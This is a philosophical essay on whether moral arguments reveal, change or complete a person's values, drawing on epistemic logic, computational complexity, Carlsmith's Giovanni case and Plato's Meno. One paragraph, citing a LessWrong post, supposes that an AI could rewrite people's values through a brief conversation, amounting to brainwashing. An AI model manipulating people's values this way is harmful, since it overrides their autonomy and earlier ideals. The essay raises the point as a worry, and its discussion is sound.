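# Whether moral arguments reveal values an agent already has or change them

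## The claim that moral arguments reveal values rather than change them

People sometimes change their moral views after hearing an argument. A man who has eaten meat for forty years may stop after hearing a case against factory farming, and a voter who favoured the death penalty may come to oppose it. Philosophers disagree about what the argument does in such cases. On one account, it reveals something the person already cared about, much as a proof reveals a consequence of axioms a mathematician already accepted. On another, it is one of the many causes that act on a mind, and it changes what the person cares about. The question belongs to ethics, to metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true) and to decision theory (the study of how an agent with given aims ought to choose).

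A version of this claim was already familiar in the 1950s. Philippa Foot's *Moral Arguments* (1958) began with writers who had absorbed much of emotivism, the theory that a moral judgement expresses or stirs up an attitude rather than reporting a fact, but who still wanted moral discussion to count as rational. Foot observed that these writers talk a great deal about giving reasons. Moral judgements need a defence, which seems to distinguish moral influence from plain pressure. But if a reason is only a remark that happens to change someone's attitude, it is hard to see how arguing with people differs from manipulating them.

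An exchange on the discussion site LessWrong, in the comments on Roko's (2009) post *Bioconservative and biomoderate singularitarian positions*, connected this problem to the limits of reasoning. One participant claimed that morality is deeper than a person's preferences, and that the right argument can create a preference or reverse an existing one. Afterwards, the participant said, the person regards the earlier position as a mistake and is much less likely to meet an argument that would move them back.

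An opponent answered that many experiences change people's preferences without teaching them anything about morality. Hostages with Stockholm syndrome come to side with their captors. Less dramatically, people who spend time with a group they dislike may find its members better than they had supposed. The opponent said that such cases show how human brains behave, and that nobody concludes from them that the kidnappers were justified. On this view, humans only roughly resemble creatures with goals, and some sensory input can rewrite those goals.

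The defender granted that many reversals are arbitrary, but thought the arguments worth attention were subtler ones that extend a preference from cases where it is obvious to cases the person had never connected with it. The opponent asked how anyone could then know that a particular change is an improvement, given that neither side could offer an objective criterion. The defender replied that people judge changes in themselves all the time, and can look forward to reacting differently. They can see some of these welcome changes only through someone else's argument, because people are not logically omniscient, meaning that they do not know everything that follows from what they know. Someone may be able to check the solution to an equation without being able to find it. The hearer still weighs the argument and decides what to conclude.

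According to the defender, then, outside arguments are not meant to change anyone's preferences directly. Yet the defender began by describing how the right argument reverses preferences. Both statements can be true only if they concern different things.

### Values, preferences and three descriptions of a change of mind

An agent is a person or anything else that makes choices, and its values are the things it cares about and treats as reasons for choosing. A value is terminal if the agent cares about it for its own sake, as a father may care about his daughter's happiness, and instrumental if the agent cares about it for what it leads to, as most people care about money. A preference is a ranking of options. The father may rank acts, preferring the train to the car, or outcomes, preferring to arrive in time for his daughter's concert rather than miss it.

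New information can reverse a person's preference between acts without changing their values. When the father hears that the railway line has closed, he comes to prefer the car, but he still ranks the outcomes as he did and cares about his daughter as before. This is uncontroversial, and it removes the apparent contradiction in the defender's position, since an argument could also reverse a person's ranking of acts without changing the value behind it. The controversial step is to treat moral arguments the same way when they contain no new information. Many of them only combine things the hearer already believed, yet the hearer ends up with a different view of what to do.

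There are at least three ways to describe what happened.

An argument *reveals* a value when it leads an agent to recognise a value the agent already had. For example, a mother divides chores, sweets and pocket money evenly among her three children because she thinks no child should lose out for being the youngest. Out of habit, though, the eldest always chooses the film on Friday nights. When the youngest points out that this is unfair in the same way, the mother agrees at once, and the children start taking turns. She already cared about equal treatment but had not noticed that it applied to Friday nights.

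An argument *changes* a value when it replaces or reverses one the agent already had. Suppose a man has always kept his word for its own sake, even when it was to his disadvantage. A friend persuades him that promises are tools for getting cooperation, and from then on he keeps only the promises that benefit him. Keeping his word used to be a terminal value for him and is now an instrumental one. None of his earlier values supported this change, and one of them conflicted with it.

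To *complete* a value is to settle a question that the agent's earlier values left open. Two brothers inherit a house and want to divide it fairly, but neither has considered whether fairness means equal halves or a larger share for the one who nursed their mother. A cousin argues for counting the nursing and persuades the brother who did none of it. That brother could have settled on equal halves without going against anything he had previously cared about, so it would be odd to say that the argument uncovered his answer. It would be equally odd to say that it overturned one, since he had never considered the question. The defender's phrase about creating a preference where there was none describes this case at least as well as it describes revealing.

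(The economists' term "revealed preference" means something else, a preference that an observer infers from a person's choices.)

It can be very hard for an observer to tell whether an argument revealed someone's values or changed them, as another of the opponent's examples shows. The opponent doubted that people who buy Christmas presents instead of sending the money to Oxfam are making a moral mistake. A woman who buys presents every year might hear the argument that the same money would do far more good as a donation, and give it away the next December. Perhaps she always cared about strangers enough to prefer the donation but had never compared the two uses of her money. Perhaps delighting her family mattered more to her than anything a charity could do, and the conversation weakened that preference. Or perhaps she cared about both and had no settled way of weighing them until the argument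 gave her one. In each case her ranking of the two acts reverses, and she might sincerely say that this is what she had valued all along, because people whose values have changed describe their past with the values they have now.

The fact that arguments move people is also weak evidence that arguments reveal values rather than change them. There is no evident reason why evolution would have given humans terminal values that persuasion cannot change. If persuasion does change them, we would still expect to see people convert and be glad they did.

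### The argument in five premises

The defender's position amounts to an argument, although the comments leave parts of it unstated. Set out in full, it goes like this:

1. An agent misses some of what its own values imply.
2. The agent can check arguments for those implications that it could not have found unaided.
3. The agent's values include what such arguments show.
4. Accepting a conclusion on that ground alone alters none of the agent's values.
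5. The conclusion does not depend on who argues or on the order in which the agent hears the arguments.

Therefore, when an agent accepts a good moral argument, it recognises a value that it already had.

The claim covers only changes of mind brought about by arguments whose steps the listener can check. Stockholm syndrome is not a counterexample, because it can develop without the captors offering their hostages any such argument. The conclusion is still ambitious, and its premises are of very different kinds.

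The mother and her Friday films illustrate the first two in their most modest form. She had a rule and a case that fell under it, but she had never put them together. Once her child did, she could check the connection in a moment. Hardly anyone denies that this happens, but how much of moral argument resembles it is open to dispute. Arguments about abortion or the duties of the rich have many steps, and they rely on analogies and imaginary cases whose relevance the hearer has to judge. A person can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but there is no equally mechanical way to check whether a fertilised egg is relevantly like a sleeping adult. If people often accept bad arguments and dismiss good ones, the ability to check carries less weight than the analogy with equations suggests.

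Being able to check an argument also does not make its conclusion one's own. A man who left the Catholic Church years ago can work out that its rules require him to fast on a certain day, yet he may feel no reason to do it. This case is easy because he has given up the premises. An agent who holds the premises but has not drawn the conclusion is a harder case. In one ordinary way of speaking, someone who thinks that nobody should hit a child in anger is already committed to not hitting his own son, even if he has never thought about his son. But people quite often drop a principle when they learn what it implies. Someone may say that all suffering matters equally, learn that this would require her to give away most of her income, and decide that she never meant *equally*. A valid argument shows only that she cannot consistently keep the premises and reject the conclusion. Logic does not settle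 whether she should accept the conclusion or give up a premise. So the third premise, that her values include what the argument shows, needs other support, such as a theory of what it is to have a value.

The words "on that ground alone" limit the fourth premise. When people hear a real argument, they also respond to the tone of voice, to a speaker they may admire or want to please, and sometimes to a photograph of a suffering animal. A pill that turned a gentle man into a murderer would change what he values, but nobody would call the pill an argument. Speech can affect a person as a pill does while also showing him that one thing follows from another. The premise concerns only the second effect, and for that it is fairly plausible. But the mother who sees that she has been unfair on Friday nights may come to care more about fairness than she did, and it is then unclear whether the argument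 only revealed that value or also strengthened it.

Suppose that two honest speakers argue for opposite conclusions, that the woman with the Christmas presents can follow and check both arguments, and that she sides permanently with whichever speaker reaches her first. Her conclusion would then depend on who telephoned first. At most one of the two conclusions can have been her view beforehand, and it is natural to suspect that neither was. The defender's remark that a person who has accepted the right argument is unlikely to meet another that moves them back does not help much, because it could be true of both conclusions.

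The damage to the claim therefore depends on which premise fails. If people are bad at checking moral arguments, some arguments may still reveal values, but less often than the people they persuade think. If the order in which people hear sound arguments decides where they end up on a question, their earlier values probably contained no answer to it, so it is more accurate to say that the winning argument completed their values than that it revealed them.

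### What turns on it

Whether moral arguments reveal values or change them affects whether persuasion can be a service to the person persuaded. An accountant who finds a refund that her client had overlooked gets him more of what he already wanted. If moral arguments reveal values, a person who offers a good one does something similar, and the hearer has reason to be grateful even if the conclusion is unwelcome. The friend who talked a man out of keeping his promises did him no such service, at least by the standards the man held beforehand. The man might well have avoided the conversation if he had foreseen the result. Arguments that complete a person's values are harder to assess. The cousin who argued about the inherited house thwarted nothing the brother cared about, but helped determine what he would care about from then on, and a different cousin might have led him to care about something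 else.

The LessWrong post *New circumstances, new values?* imagines a conversation that amounts to brainwashing. Talking to someone for a short while is legal and seems morally acceptable, while most people think it bad to turn others into obedient followers who betray their earlier ideals. These judgements are compatible as long as ten minutes of talk cannot rewrite most people's goals. The post suggests that an AI might be able to do it, and notes that people have fallen in love in less time. If so, neither people's stated preferences nor those inferred from their choices will be enough to protect them. The fact that a speaker used only conversation would no longer show that the listener's values were left alone, and one would need an account of which effects of speech count as showing people what they value.

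The claim also bears on whether a past moral view can be a mistake by its holder's own standards. A retired manager who spent years hiring only friends of friends may now say "I was wrong". If he already cared about giving applicants a fair chance but had not seen what that required, the description is accurate, because he was failing at something he was trying to do. If he came to care about fairness only later, he can still condemn what he did, but by a standard his younger self did not share. "I was different then" would be closer to the truth. In that case, a rejected applicant who complained at the time would have had to appeal to something other than the manager's own values.

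The defender in the 2009 exchange went further and held that one person can call another morally mistaken in this sense if the first has the right model of the second. This holds even if no argument would convince the other person in a reasonable time, or if some other argument would lead them into moral ruin. The view is attractive because it separates being right from being persuasive, so a person who refuses to listen can still be wrong. But it also makes the accusation easy to make. Anyone who wants to overrule another person's judgement can claim to know what she values deep down and dismiss her protests, since on this view she may be wrong about that too. The accusation is therefore sound only if the model of her is right, and there must be some way to find out if it is wrong.

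## Why an agent does not know everything its own values imply

The mother who let her eldest child choose every Friday film had missed a consequence of her own rule about equal treatment. Logicians have studied such lapses since the 1960s, mostly as lapses in knowledge. They define them by contrast with an ideal called logical omniscience. An agent is logically omniscient if, whenever it knows the sentences p₁ to pₙ and q follows from them, it also knows q. A sentence follows from others if it cannot be false while they are all true.

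Nobody is logically omniscient, meaning that nobody knows everything that follows from what they know. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) points out that he can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing Fermat's Last Theorem, and the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. He also cites the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's observation that if people were logically omniscient, we could not explain why they think over facts they already know, which is most of what philosophers do.

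### How the standard account of knowledge implies omniscience

The most widely used formal account of knowledge wrongly implies that everyone is logically omniscient. It goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) and relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. Suppose Anna knows that her brother is in either Lisbon or Porto, but not which. He is in Lisbon in some of the worlds compatible with what she knows and in Porto in the others. He is in Portugal in all of them, so she knows that he is in Portugal. On this account, an agent knows q exactly when q is true in every world compatible with what the agent knows.

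Suppose that Anna knows p₁ to pₙ and that q follows from them. All of p₁ to pₙ are true in every world compatible with what she knows. Since q follows from them, q is also true in every one of those worlds, so by the definition Anna knows q. The proof does not depend on whether she has thought about q or how long it would take her to work it out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* derives the same result from two principles. The first is that the agent knows every theorem of logic. The second, called axiom K, is that an agent who knows "if p then q" and knows p also knows q. So whenever "if p then q" is a theorem, an agent who knows p also knows q. Logicians disagree about several further principles, such as whether an agent who doesn't know something always knows that it doesn't. They can drop those principles by changing which worlds count as compatible with the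 agent's knowledge, but axiom K holds whichever worlds count.

Hintikka saw the problem himself. He wrote that one cannot infer that someone who knows p also knows q merely because q follows from p, since "the person in question may fail to see that p entails q". His first response was to change the vocabulary by calling it "indefensible" for a person to deny q when it follows from what he knows. Such a person may be perfectly rational and would stop denying q if someone showed him the proof. Critics, including Roderick Chisholm, objected that "indefensible" reproaches the person for what is only a limit of his capacities. The objection applies to values too. The mother's Friday arrangement was indefensible in Hintikka's sense, and perhaps she should have noticed. But she would hardly deserve that reproach if seeing the connection had taken a thousand steps.

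### Why no finite reasoner can keep up

Every belief has infinitely many consequences, because any sentence p implies "p or q" for every sentence q. A finite mind cannot store them all. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people should not try to, because collecting trivial consequences would clutter their minds and leave no time for anything else. For example, someone who believes that hitting a child is wrong has no reason to work out that either hitting a child is wrong or Paris is in France.

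An agent also cannot meet the lower standard of answering correctly whenever someone asks whether q follows from what it accepts. To answer, it must determine whether the sentence "if p₁ to pₙ, then q" is valid, meaning true however one interprets its non-logical words. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can do this correctly for every sentence of first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some". A program that lists every possible proof will eventually find one if the sentence is valid, but it may run forever if the sentence is not. While the program is still running, there is no general way to tell whether it will ever find a proof.

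Propositional logic is simpler. It has only "and", "or", "not" and "if", and listing every combination of true and false for an argument's simple sentences always settles whether the argument is valid. But n simple sentences have 2ⁿ combinations, so the list for 300 of them would have about 10⁹⁰ rows, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A single row in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false is enough to show that an argument is *invalid*. Such a row is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets someone check an answer quickly without having found it. Nobody knows of a comparably short kind of certificate that every valid argument has. Computer scientists call the problem of deciding validity coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the problems in which a "no" has a short certificate, and "complete" means that a fast method for this problem would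 provide one for every problem in the class. Almost all specialists doubt that a fast method exists, since it would mean that finding solutions is never much harder than checking them.

These results concern how fast the difficulty grows as questions get longer, and by themselves they imply nothing about any single question. Aaronson raises this problem about chess, where perfect play on an ordinary board would take something like 10⁶⁰ steps. Because that number is fixed, a theorem about ever larger boards does not strictly explain why nobody can play perfectly. He replies that growth rates have usually been a good guide in practice. Still, the mother missed a single short step, and undecidability is a poor explanation for that. The theorems do show that an agent far cleverer and more conscientious than she is would also miss some of what follows from its views.

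Ian Hacking gave a more ordinary explanation in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). A person can know p, know that if p then q, and know how to combine the two, but still not know q because she has never thought to do so.

### Separating what an agent believes from what follows

The crudest solution is to say that an agent's knowledge is just a list of sentences, which may or may not include their consequences. Aaronson rejects this because it doesn't explain how or why anyone knows anything. It is also unclear which sentences belong on the list. You have probably seen before that 91 is not prime but may need a moment to recall it, whereas you have probably never thought about 83,190 but can tell immediately that it isn't prime. Similarly, with moral views, few people have ever considered whether it is wrong to steal a blind man's umbrella, but nobody needs time to think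 about it.

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, distinguished the beliefs an agent actually holds, which are explicit, from its implicit beliefs, which include everything that follows from what it believes. Possible worlds describe implicit beliefs adequately. Levesque modeled explicit beliefs with "situations", which can make a sentence true, false, both or neither. Thus an agent can explicitly believe p, and explicitly believe that either p is false or q is true, without explicitly believing q. Levesque also wanted a logic that a computer could handle more easily. His explicit believers are still ideal reasoners in a modest sense, since they draw every inference that holds in all situations.

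Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985) extended this logic to several agents and to beliefs about beliefs. It also introduced a logic of awareness, in which an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. An explicit belief is then an implicit belief that the agent is aware of. For example, a landlord might think that nobody should profit from another person's misfortune, but never have thought of his late-payment fees in those terms. If his fees do profit from misfortune, he implicitly believes that he shouldn't charge them, but he is not aware of the thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agents in such logics do not have to work out their implicit knowledge and are not responsible for answering questions that depend on it. Hintikka's criticism therefore does not apply to the landlord, at least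 until someone points out the connection to him.

A lack of awareness explains the landlord's case better than it explains the case of mathematicians, who knew of Fermat's Last Theorem and had the concepts to understand it for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it. Defining awareness to cover only the sentences a person can work out would name the limit without explaining it.

Hintikka later suggested another repair: letting agents treat some impossible worlds as possible. The mother might have described a week in which she treats her children equally and the eldest chooses the film, as always. Such a week is impossible, but she thought it was possible because she had not noticed the contradiction. This describes her mistake well. But if impossible worlds can contain anything, knowing one thing never guarantees knowing another, so the logic needs further conditions to specify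 which consequences an agent sees.

Stalnaker thought the deeper problem was that the same information can be available for one purpose and not for another. In an example of his that Aaronson repeats, most people can fairly quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, for instance by working out 40² − 3², but far fewer could name the prime factors of 1591. Both answers contain the same information, so it is hard to say whether someone who can do only the first knows the factors. Stalnaker thought this difficulty arises because we judge what people know by which questions they can answer, and their ability to answer depends on how the question is worded.

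Aaronson takes up this diagnosis by treating knowledge as knowing *how* to answer a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. People know a quick method for multiplying but not for factoring, and this is not a contradiction. He also shows that an agent can have every ability that follows from certain basic ones without being able to compute everything. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed a few operations, including addition and multiplication, and rules for combining and repeating them. The functions that can be built this way are exactly those a computer can calculate in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

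Any one question belongs to many families of questions, some easier than others. It can be hard to tell whether a large number is composite (has factors other than itself and one), but it is trivial if the number ends in 0. You can tell at once that 432,150 is composite if you notice the last digit. Aaronson concludes that knowing the answer depends on having a fast method for some family and recognising that the question belongs to it.

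This fits the mother better than any of the logics does. She had a quick and reliable way of dividing things among her children, but she had not thought of choosing the film as something to divide. The landlord's case is less clear. Nobody disputes that 432,150 ends in 0, but people do disagree about whether late fees count as profiting from misfortune. The landlord could deny that they do without making a logical mistake. Aaronson does not claim to have solved the general problem. He thinks complexity theory answers it satisfactorily only in the limiting case where the questions grow without bound.

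### Betting on a conclusion before working it out

An agent that has not worked out whether q follows may still have to act. It then faces logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a claim that reasoning alone could settle. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this, because it gives every logical truth a probability of one. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, pointed out in 1967 that to comply fully with the theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must first compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. In a paper the same year, Hacking proposed relaxing the theory so that a person's probabilities need only respect the logical connections that the person knows about.

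*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a precise condition for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has worked out whether they are true. It imagines a market with a share for every sentence. A share pays one dollar if its sentence is true, so its price works as a probability. The prices are reasonable if no trader using a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Suppose the market kept charging thirty cents for shares that pay if a particular uncomputed digit of pi is a 7, but only about one in ten of those digits turned out to be a 7. A trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly selling those shares. To prevent this, the price has to settle near ten cents until someone computes the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can set prices that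 meet their condition, though the program is far too slow to be practical.

People can be unsure what their values require in the same way they can be unsure of a digit of pi. Suppose a pharmacist has forty doses of a scarce drug, and her only aim is to save as many patients as possible. Her aim and the medical facts together determine which schedule is best, but she cannot check all the alternatives before the morning. She may be 80% confident in one schedule, and she might be wrong.

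Uncertainty about one's own values may not always be like this. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith doubts that people are already committed to some definite procedure for working out their values and are unsure only of what it will produce. Most people have no explicit plan for doing this, and finding an implicit one in their habits and reactions takes a good deal of interpretation. He contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" in a slot that fixes what it wants. The robot could be unsure which factory to build, but anyone could read its aim in the slot. The pharmacist resembles the robot only because she has a single aim.

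### Giovanni's three judgements

One of Carlsmith's characters, Giovanni, is not so lucky. He believes that:

(a) it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit;
(b) it is permissible to buy a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child;
(c) there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Each of these three beliefs is fairly common. Any two of them can be true together, but then the third must be false.

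| Giovanni keeps | It follows that | So he gives up |
|---|---|---|
| (a) and (c) | buying the suit is wrong | (b) |
| (b) and (c) | he may let the child drown | (a) |
| (a) and (b) | the cases differ in some way that matters | (c) |

All three arguments are valid, and Giovanni believes all their premises. This is a problem for the idea of an implicit commitment, a conclusion that follows from what an agent accepts, whether or not the agent has noticed it. Giovanni is implicitly committed both to the view that buying the suit is wrong and to the view that it is not. The possible-worlds account has a worse problem. No possible world makes all three judgements true, so no world is compatible with what he believes. Any sentence is then true in "all" such worlds, because there are none, and so he implicitly believes every sentence. Levesque's situations avoid this result, but they give Giovanni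 no reason to prefer one row of the table to another.

Even if Giovanni could see every consequence of his beliefs at once, he might still not know what to think about the suit. The mother, by contrast, lacked only a logical connection, and seeing it settled the matter.

Harman's distinction between implication and inference explains why. Implication is a relation between propositions, so (a) and (c) imply that (b) is false even if nobody believes them. A person makes an inference when he changes his beliefs for a reason. Giovanni can therefore accept the implication and still give up (a) or (c) instead of (b), like the woman who decided that she had never meant *equally*.

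The advice to follow an argument wherever it leads does not settle which of his three judgements Giovanni should give up, because the conclusion depends on which two the speaker chooses as premises. A fundraiser will start with the drowning child and the lack of any difference between the cases, and conclude that Giovanni should give the money. Someone defending the purchase could start with the drowning child and the harmlessness of the purchase, and conclude that distance must matter somehow. Neither has made a logical mistake. Harman also thought it could be reasonable to keep beliefs that one knows to be inconsistent if one sees no good way to repair them, so it may be reasonable for Giovanni to leave the conflict unresolved for now.

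### Whether a ranking existed before the question

Defenders of the view that arguments reveal values can reply that people hold some beliefs more firmly than others. Carlsmith stipulates that Giovanni would give up (c) if he had to give up one of the three. So perhaps the three were never tied, and he was surer of (a) and (b) all along. The argument would then have shown him what (a) and (b) already implied, which is that the two cases differ. On this reading, the fundraiser's argument did reveal something about Giovanni's values, though not what the fundraiser was hoping for.

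This reply is sometimes right. Suppose Giovanni has said for years that a doctor owes more to the patient in front of her than to strangers abroad, and has lived accordingly. He accepted (c) only this morning, because someone asked him what the difference was and he couldn't think of one. Then there is evidence from before the question that he held (c) less firmly than the others, and dropping it returns him to a view he already had.

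But the mere fact that he *would* give up (c) is much weaker evidence. There may be a fact about which side of a coin would land up if someone flicked it in a particular way, but that doesn't mean the coin was showing that side beforehand. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a man called Bob, whose choice of a procedure for resolving his moral conflicts might depend on the weather, his breakfast, or the order in which he had read certain books. Bob would do something in every fully described situation, but that doesn't show that one of these responses carries out a plan he already had and the rest are noise. Giovanni might likewise give up (c) if he is standing in the shop when the question comes, and (b) if he has just walked past a pond. Experiments that make people choose between a principle and one of their own choices are hard to interpret for the same reason.

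There may also be no single measure of how firmly Giovanni holds (a), (b), and (c). He may feel (a) most intensely, rely on (b) most often, and defend (c) most readily. If he had to choose between them two at a time, his preferences could even be circular, like those of Francene, another of Carlsmith's characters, who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. There would then be many facts about how Giovanni responds, but no ranking of (a), (b), and (c).

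Even if there is a ranking that puts (b) well above (c), he still needs a reason to follow it. He may hold (b) so firmly because giving it up would be expensive, and he might be ashamed to learn this. Logic doesn't require him to keep whatever he holds most firmly. If he accepts a rule that he should, that rule is one more of his attitudes, and it can conflict with his wish not to decide moral questions based on money. He could look for a higher rule to settle that conflict, but he may be just as torn about higher rules. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about the best voting procedure to "vote on it using the best procedure".

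Even a ranking with undisputed authority would not settle which difference between the cases matters. If Giovanni gives up (c), he learns only that some difference does. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how logicians distinguish knowing that somebody murdered Dave from knowing who did.) The difference could be distance, or the fact that many other people could also save the distant child, or his being less sure that the money would help. If distance is what matters, he might be free to ignore a child drowning on the far side of the world whom he could save by pressing a button that ruined his suit. If it is the number of other possible rescuers, he might be free to walk past the pond whenever there was a crowd. He may be unable to accept either implication, which would give him a new set of judgements that cannot all be true. Or he may have no view about buttons and crowds.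 In that case, even if he was always going to give up (c), his earlier values did not determine what he would put in its place.

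## Recognising a sound moral argument and finding one

Giovanni cannot say what difference between the pond and the shop would justify treating them differently. If a friend suggested one, he would have to decide whether it was the difference he had been looking for. Plato raises the general problem in *Meno*. After Socrates and his visitor Meno fail to define virtue, Meno asks how Socrates can look for something without knowing what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma. Nobody can search for what he knows, because he already has it, or for what he does not know, because he has no idea what to look for.

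### The square on the diagonal

Socrates answers by questioning one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never learned geometry. He draws a square with sides of two feet, which has an area of four square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet. Socrates gets him to count, and the boy sees that this square would contain four copies of the original, or sixteen square feet. The boy then tries three feet, which gives nine square feet, and admits that he does not know the answer.

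Socrates puts four of the original squares together to make one large square. He draws a diagonal across each of them, so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts its square in half, so the tilted square contains four halves of two square feet each, eight in all. Its side is the diagonal of the original square. The boy would have struggled to give this length in feet, because it is the square root of eight, about 2.83, and no fraction equals it exactly. Socrates had invited him to point to the line if he preferred not to calculate.

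Plato's explanation is that the boy was remembering. Nobody had taught him geometry in this life and the answers were his own, so his soul must have known them before he was born, though Socrates adds that he is not altogether confident of everything he has said. The claim that moral arguments reveal values can rest on a similar inference, that people who recognise a conclusion must have had it all along. But a simpler explanation is that the boy knew the answer had to be a square of eight square feet and could count, so he could recognise it once Socrates had drawn it, whether or not he had known it before. Similarly, a woman who hears a moral argument and feels that she has always known its conclusion may have had a standard that the conclusion met, without already holding the conclusion itself.

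The boy's agreement alone would have been weak evidence, since he had been just as sure, wrongly, that doubling a square's sides doubles its area. He found his mistake by counting. Meno has nothing comparable to count when he looks for virtue. He can reject a definition that has a counterexample, but he cannot describe what he wants precisely enough to confirm that a definition is right.

### Why some answers are easier to check than to find

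The defender in the 2009 exchange compared moral arguments to equations that a person can check but not solve. Factoring is similar. Suppose you want two whole numbers greater than one whose product is 8,051. If you tried the prime numbers in order, you would fail 22 times before you reached 83. But if someone tells you that the answer is 83 × 97, you can confirm it with a single multiplication. The two factors are a certificate, because you can check them without trusting the person who found them or knowing how she did it.

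Computer scientists compare multiplying and factoring by how fast the work grows as the numbers get longer. Aaronson notes that multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, so numbers ten times as long take about a hundred times the work. The fastest known method of factoring an n-digit number takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps, which eventually outgrows every fixed power of n. Most of the cryptography on the internet relies on this gap.

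P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, because anyone who can solve a problem quickly can check a proposed answer quickly. Nearly all specialists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard either, and it could turn out to be easy even if other problems in NP are not. Aaronson compares a world in which P equals NP to one where everybody who can appreciate a great symphony could also compose one.

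People do check answers that they could not have found, whatever the best possible computer program could do, so the defender can do without the conjecture. But moral arguments must have something like the two factors, a short piece of evidence that settles the matter for anyone who examines it.

A mathematical proof is quick to check once it is written out, but can be much harder to find. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could find a proof of at most n symbols, if one exists. The machine could try every string up to that length, but Aaronson reckons that for n = 1000 the universe would run down long before it finished. Gödel thought that a machine able to find proofs in about n or n² steps could replace the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. That exception is a large one in ethics, because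 people disagree about the starting premises at least as much as about what follows from them.

### Reflective equilibrium as a search

Many moral philosophers aim for what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, rather than trying to derive their views from axioms. A person begins with general principles and judgements about particular cases, and adjusts whichever seem less secure until they all fit together.

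*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) gives a way to calculate how well a person's principles and judgements fit together. In this theory, she either accepts or rejects each one. Two that support each other have a positive constraint between them, which she satisfies by accepting both or rejecting both. If two conflict, the constraint is negative, and she satisfies it by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each constraint has a weight, and the coherence of her views increases with the total weight of the constraints she satisfies.

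Take the man who has eaten meat for forty years. Suppose he firmly believes that causing needless suffering is wrong, but rejects the view that eating meat is wrong and the view that wearing leather is wrong. Let the constraint between meat and leather have a weight of 3, because the two practices are so alike, and let each of them have a constraint of weight 2 with his belief about suffering. All three constraints are positive. If he keeps the belief about suffering, he has four options:

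| He accepts that it is wrong to | Constraints he satisfies | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| do neither | meat–leather | 3 |
| eat meat only | suffering–meat | 2 |
| wear leather only | suffering–leather | 2 |
| do either | all three | 7 |

If he changes one view at a time, and only when the change makes his views more coherent, he will stay where he is. Objecting to meat while keeping his leather shoes would lower the total from 3 to 2. But a speaker who proposes both changes together lets him quickly see that they would raise the total from 3 to 7. He might never have thought of this combination himself. The comparison with equations works well in this small case.

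Checking every combination of views becomes less practical as the number of views grows. With 30 principles and judgements, there are 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, ways of accepting or rejecting them. A person who considered one combination every second would need 34 years. A computer could check them all quickly, but 100 views have about 1.27 × 10³⁰ combinations, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion a second.

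There are better methods than trying every combination, but Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding the most coherent one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Their proof uses a problem called MAX CUT, which is like seating guests at two tables to separate as many feuding pairs as possible. If the guests are beliefs, the feuds are negative constraints and the tables are "accept" and "reject", the best seating plan gives the most coherent set of beliefs. A fast method for finding that set would therefore solve every seating problem quickly. Since MAX CUT is NP-complete, P would then equal NP.

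So it is probably impossible to find the most coherent set of views quickly in every case. That set is also hard to *recognise*. Anyone can add up the weights for two sets of views and see which has more. But to know that a set is the best, a person has to know that no other set is more coherent, and nobody knows of a short certificate that would always show this. The exception is a set that satisfies every constraint, as the last row of the table does, because nothing can be more coherent. But people usually need reflective equilibrium because their views conflict and they cannot satisfy every constraint. In such cases, a person can often check that a speaker's proposal is more coherent than her present views, but not that she would arrive at it if she considered all the alternatives.

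One reply is that good approximations are enough. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) notes that computers can solve such problems exactly at useful sizes and approximately at larger ones. Thagard and Verbeurgt also adapted a method guaranteed to reach, on average, at least 87.8% of the greatest possible weight. But coherence itself is not what we care about, and two sets of views with nearly the same weight can disagree about whether to eat meat. Wright, in *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, criticises the theory as an account of human reasoning. One difficulty is that if people use shortcuts that often miss the most coherent set, it is doubtful that they were looking for it. In that case, the set has less claim to be what they valued all along.

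A more serious problem is that a set of views and its exact opposite are equally coherent. If the man swaps everything he accepts with everything he rejects, the same pairs are still on the same side, so the total weight doesn't change. In the example, he could also score 7 by rejecting the belief that causing needless suffering is wrong and changing nothing else. This takes one change of view, whereas becoming a consistent vegetarian takes two. The table leaves this option out only because the example holds that belief fixed.

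Thagard and Verbeurgt's solution is to give some beliefs priority without guaranteeing that they will be accepted. In science these are the results of observation and experiment. They admit that it is less obvious which beliefs could have this priority in ethics. A defender of the view that arguments reveal values might choose the person's own firmest judgements, and the man's belief about suffering is a good candidate. Giovanni's case is harder because the theory deals only with constraints between pairs, and any two of his three judgements are compatible, although all three together are not.

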